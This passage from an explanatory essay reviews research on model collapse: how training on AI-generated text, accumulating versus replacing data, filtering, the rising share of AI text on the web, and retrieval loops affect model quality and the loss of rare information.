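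This is the clearest evidence here that training a model on its own false statement can entrench the falsehood. The effect is modest, and a model that chooses a false option in a test may not volunteer it in conversation. Each model also relearned its own mistakes within a single course of training, with a reward that encouraged this, whereas BIML's loop runs through publication, scraping and other companies' models. None of these groups tested that loop, which could be done on a small scale by planting a known falsehood in one model's training data and counting how often it appears in the output of the third or fourth model in the chain.

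## How serious the danger is outside the laboratory

In the experiments with the worst damage, the researchers threw away most or all of the earlier data after each round, unlike in real training. Even the milder version of the Nature experiment kept only a random 10% of the original articles and replaced the other 90%. Rylan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at Stanford, objects to this in *Comments on Shumailov et al*. Real training sets grow. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. On the web, new chatbot text appears alongside the old pages without replacing them.

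### When the old data stay

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations directly. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Under "replace", they trained each new model only on stories generated by the model before it. Under "accumulate", they trained it on the original stories plus everything the earlier models had generated. Error on unseen stories rose under replace, but stayed level or fell under accumulate. The larger training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens to the rare material in human text.

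The mathematics uses a much simpler model. Suppose a number depends on d inputs through fixed weights, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then produces T new examples from its own estimate, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare the expected squared error of the nth model in the two cases:

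- Replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- Accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. It stays small because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate only 1/n as far, and squaring gives 1/n². In an intermediate case, where the dataset grows but contains only generated examples, the terms are 1/n instead of 1/n², and the error grows slowly but without limit.

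| Model in the sequence (n) | Replace | Growing, but all generated | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the error but doesn't remove it. Noise from the second batch shifts the estimate by half the size of that noise, and every later model keeps the shift because each one copies it into the next batch. In McGraw's guitar comparison, the note would continue without building to a howl.

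The proof assumes a linear rule, more examples than inputs, equal batches and no new human data. The assumption that matters most for BIML is that the noise is random and new each time. Random mistakes partly cancel out because they go in different directions, but a chatbot that gives thousands of people the 100 mg dose makes the same mistake every time, so those mistakes don't cancel out.

Keeping the old data also largely prevents the bell curve from narrowing. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the variance that remains when data accumulate. With 100 numbers per round, about 98% of the original variance remains no matter how many rounds are run. If each round's data replace the previous round's, less than 1% remains after 500 rounds.

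The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a sequence of image models on photographs of faces, and error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories, so the tails of a distribution can shrink even with accumulation.

### Smaller budgets and stubborn mistakes

Under accumulate, every model trains on more data than the last, which takes more and more compute. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a compromise in which the pool of data keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Error was higher than under accumulate and lower than under replace, and it usually levelled off. They saw this in five settings, including small language models trained from scratch, but they have no proof. They also assumed that no one filters the data, which they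 consider a pessimistic assumption.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger think this compromise is closest to what companies do (*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, 2026). Published descriptions of the GPT, Llama and Phi models show that developers reuse old datasets and add newer web text.

Average error can stay level even as rare information is lost. Suppose the original pages sometimes mention loss of taste as a side effect, and generated pages never do. If nine batches of generated pages are added to one batch of original pages, all the same size, the original pages become a tenth of the pool. A sample of fixed size then contains about a tenth as many mentions of the side effect, even though nobody has deleted a page, and the average error barely changes.

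Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give a more pessimistic result. They also study a linear model, but their synthetic examples follow a wrong rule. If p is the synthetic share of N training examples and c² measures how wrong the rule is, the error is roughly

σ²d/N + p²c².

More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c². The paper's abstract says that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* restates this as 0.1%. Any constant share of synthetic data leaves some floor, so neither figure is a threshold. At 1%, with σ² and c² both equal to 1, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term stays above it until there are 10,000 examples per input. "Collapse" here means that extra data eventually stop helping, not that the model starts producing nonsense.

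The result depends on the synthetic data staying equally wrong as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2-style language models on children's stories. Moderate amounts of good generated text slowed the models' improvement. The researchers predicted that this improvement would eventually plateau, but they did not observe a plateau.

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), Wang, Niu and Li let the generated data improve along with the models. In each round, the developer adds fresh real data and new model output to everything kept from earlier rounds. They assume only that the training method would converge on clean data at some steady rate, and that the measure of distance between distributions behaves in a standard way. Training still converges to the true distribution, either at the method's own rate or at a rate set by the share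 of real data, whichever is slower. For example, if error on clean data is proportional to 1/√t after t rounds, halving it takes four times as many rounds. If only a quarter of the data is real, it takes sixteen times as many.

Wang and colleagues also show that if the real data have a constant bias, the models converge to that bias. People learn from chatbots and can repeat their mistakes in human-written pages. If someone believes the 100 mg dose and repeats it in her own words, adding more human pages like hers to the training data won't correct the mistake.

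### Who chooses what gets through

All these calculations leave out the effect of people choosing which generated text to post. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the Nature paper, told Communications of the ACM that people filter out much of the false or nonsensical text a chatbot writes, which improves the training data. Gal thinks model collapse is important for AI companies to consider but not an imminent disaster.

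The essayist Gwern goes further in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, arguing that old model output can be worth training on. If a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice can add as much as ten bits of information. A comment that points out a mistake is more useful, because a later model can learn from both the error and its correction. Output can also store the results of computation. The rules of chess already determine every good move, but a language model that trains on a strong chess program's games still gains some of the program's skill.

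Gwern's argument works best where somebody can recognise a good answer. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are obvious nonsense and another 1% are plausible mistakes, and that users hold back 90% of the nonsense but only 10% of the mistakes. The published text then contains nine plausible mistakes for every piece of nonsense. Selection has reduced the total number of errors, but most of those that remain are plausible mistakes, such as the 100 mg dose, that the next reader will also miss.

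Developers can filter again before training. Yunzhen Feng of New York University, who co-wrote *Strong Model Collapse*, described one method to Communications of the ACM, in which a model scores generated text by its confidence in the words and the developer discards text with low scores. Feng said results vary, and improve with several models, human assessments or fixed rules. But a confidence filter could easily harm the tail, since rare statements tend to get low scores. Gambetta and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the documents their model predicted worst, and prevented most of the damage.

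In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), models from four families all fell below their starting scores on two programming tests after five rounds of training on their own code, even though code should be relatively easy to filter because a developer can run it. Review by the model itself or from outside changed the size of the drop but did not reliably prevent it. *SynthSentry* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but give developers no procedure for judging a collection of unlabelled text.

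Outsiders can't easily tell how well the leading companies filter their training data. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic "textbook" data and filtered web text, so it evidently thought selected model output was useful. But Vu and colleagues found that technical reports since 2023 generally omit the make-up of the training data. In 2025, Meta said only that Llama 4 was trained on public data, licensed data, and information from its own products, which isn't enough to work out how many false statements got through.

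### How much of the web is generated

The most thorough estimate of how much of the web contains AI text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and corrected for the mistakes of two AI detectors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

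Generated text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to. The share was 11.6% in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least central. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less generated text, but could also miss rare material, because the least central group consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. One example is a Swedish rabbit breeder's site, which may contain facts about rabbits that appear nowhere else.

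In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure for July 2026. Working for the Pew Research Center, they found that one detector flagged 10% of English-language pages, and they didn't correct for its errors. Differences in sampling, in which pages were counted, and in the correction for detector errors probably explain some of the gap. The focus on English doesn't explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

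Estimates for new pages are higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. The marketing company Graphite found that AI has written around half of new English-language articles since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). That share has held steady, but AI's share of all pages can keep rising as new pages are added.

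None of these figures measures how much of the text is wrong. A correct page may count toward the 24% because its human author asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar, while a false answer that someone copies out by hand does not. The estimates supply one of the numbers needed to work out whether errors multiply, but the others are missing.

### Better models on a dirtier web

The newest language models are much better than earlier ones, which is evidence that generated text is not ruining models in general. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025 and has since risen many times over. The generated share of the web grew faster than before over roughly the same period.

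This is strong evidence against general collapse so far, but weak evidence about BIML's narrower concerns. A model that can solve research-level mathematics may still lack information about an uncommon side effect or repeat a false date. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training on generated answers, because a computer can often check them. Finally, the record doesn't show whether a cleaner web would have made the same models better, for example on obscure subjects.

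### Collapse through search

Generated data can do some damage without anyone training a new model on it. Many chatbots now search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If one of those pages came from the chatbot's own earlier answer, the chatbot can be drawing on its own output within days of producing it.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this at Graphite with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a model real web pages and asked it the same question ten times. They then had a model expand an answer into an article, added the article to the pages, and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. For questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", this meant every answer named the same people. In that example,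 xQc went from half the answers to all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first, disappeared.

In the most realistic version, the original pages stayed available, and a search could return either those or the new articles. Collapse was only slightly less common, at 77% for questions that compare named things and 75% for more general ones. But 32% of the general questions already had near-identical answers before any generated article was added, so the 75% figure overstates the effect. Without generated articles, the answers didn't collapse.

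The models cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 7.4% of the human-written pages and 9.4% of the other AI-written ones. After Druck and Smith allowed for differences in quality, being based on a model's own answers still raised an article's chance of being cited by that model by about 26 percentage points. Other AI-written pages had no such advantage, so the size of the feedback loop depends on how often a chatbot retrieves articles based on its own answers, which Druck and Smith couldn't measure. They found that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 appeared to be AI-written, up from 38.9% in January.

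The simulations leave out new human pages, which would probably slow the narrowing. They also leave out factual questions, because the answers to those ought to agree. The study therefore measures variety and doesn't test whether a factual error, such as a wrong dose, would spread. The preference for self-authored pages could plausibly spread such errors, but someone would have to test this.

This loop resembles BIML's old entry on looped input more than recursive pollution, because the output returns through the prompt without any training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that repeated use of a fixed model sometimes increases variety. A search company can remove a bad page and get better answers at once, but a company that has trained a model on the page can't undo the effect so easily.

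### The missing side effect and the wrong dose

McGraw's claim about the tail holds up fairly well, and some of the best support for it comes from sceptics. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight different meanings of "model collapse". They conclude that a catastrophic loss of performance is unlikely but that "real tail data and modes will be lost", though it is unclear how much and how fast. There are also signs of narrowing on the web itself, as a study quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) links the growth of AI text to less variety of meaning.

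The loss needn't be permanent, since a developer can give the old pages more weight or let the model search for them. Models can also pass rare knowledge to one another. Vu and colleagues found that training on other models' output taught models things missing from their own data, although it made them more alike on shared tasks. People about whom little has been written are most at risk. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Communications of the ACM that minorities could disappear from a model's picture of the world in this way, but that researchers have hardly studied the problem.

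The claim about errors has much less support. Of the eight meanings that Schaeffer and colleagues list, the appearance of made-up data is the closest to BIML's concern, but they don't assess it in their closing forecast. The theory suggests that a shared mistake can last, because it stays in the data as more accumulates and readers won't filter out mistakes that look right. But BIML's warning that pollution will get out of control depends on errors multiplying, and nobody has shown that they do on the web.

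Researchers could look for recursive pollution with existing data. Visokay and colleagues used 71 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2026. A similar sample could show how often a particular false statement appeared before and after chatbots began repeating it, and researchers could question successive models to see whether they picked it up. If the count kept rising after the first chatbot had stopped making the mistake, that would be good evidence for BIML's claim.
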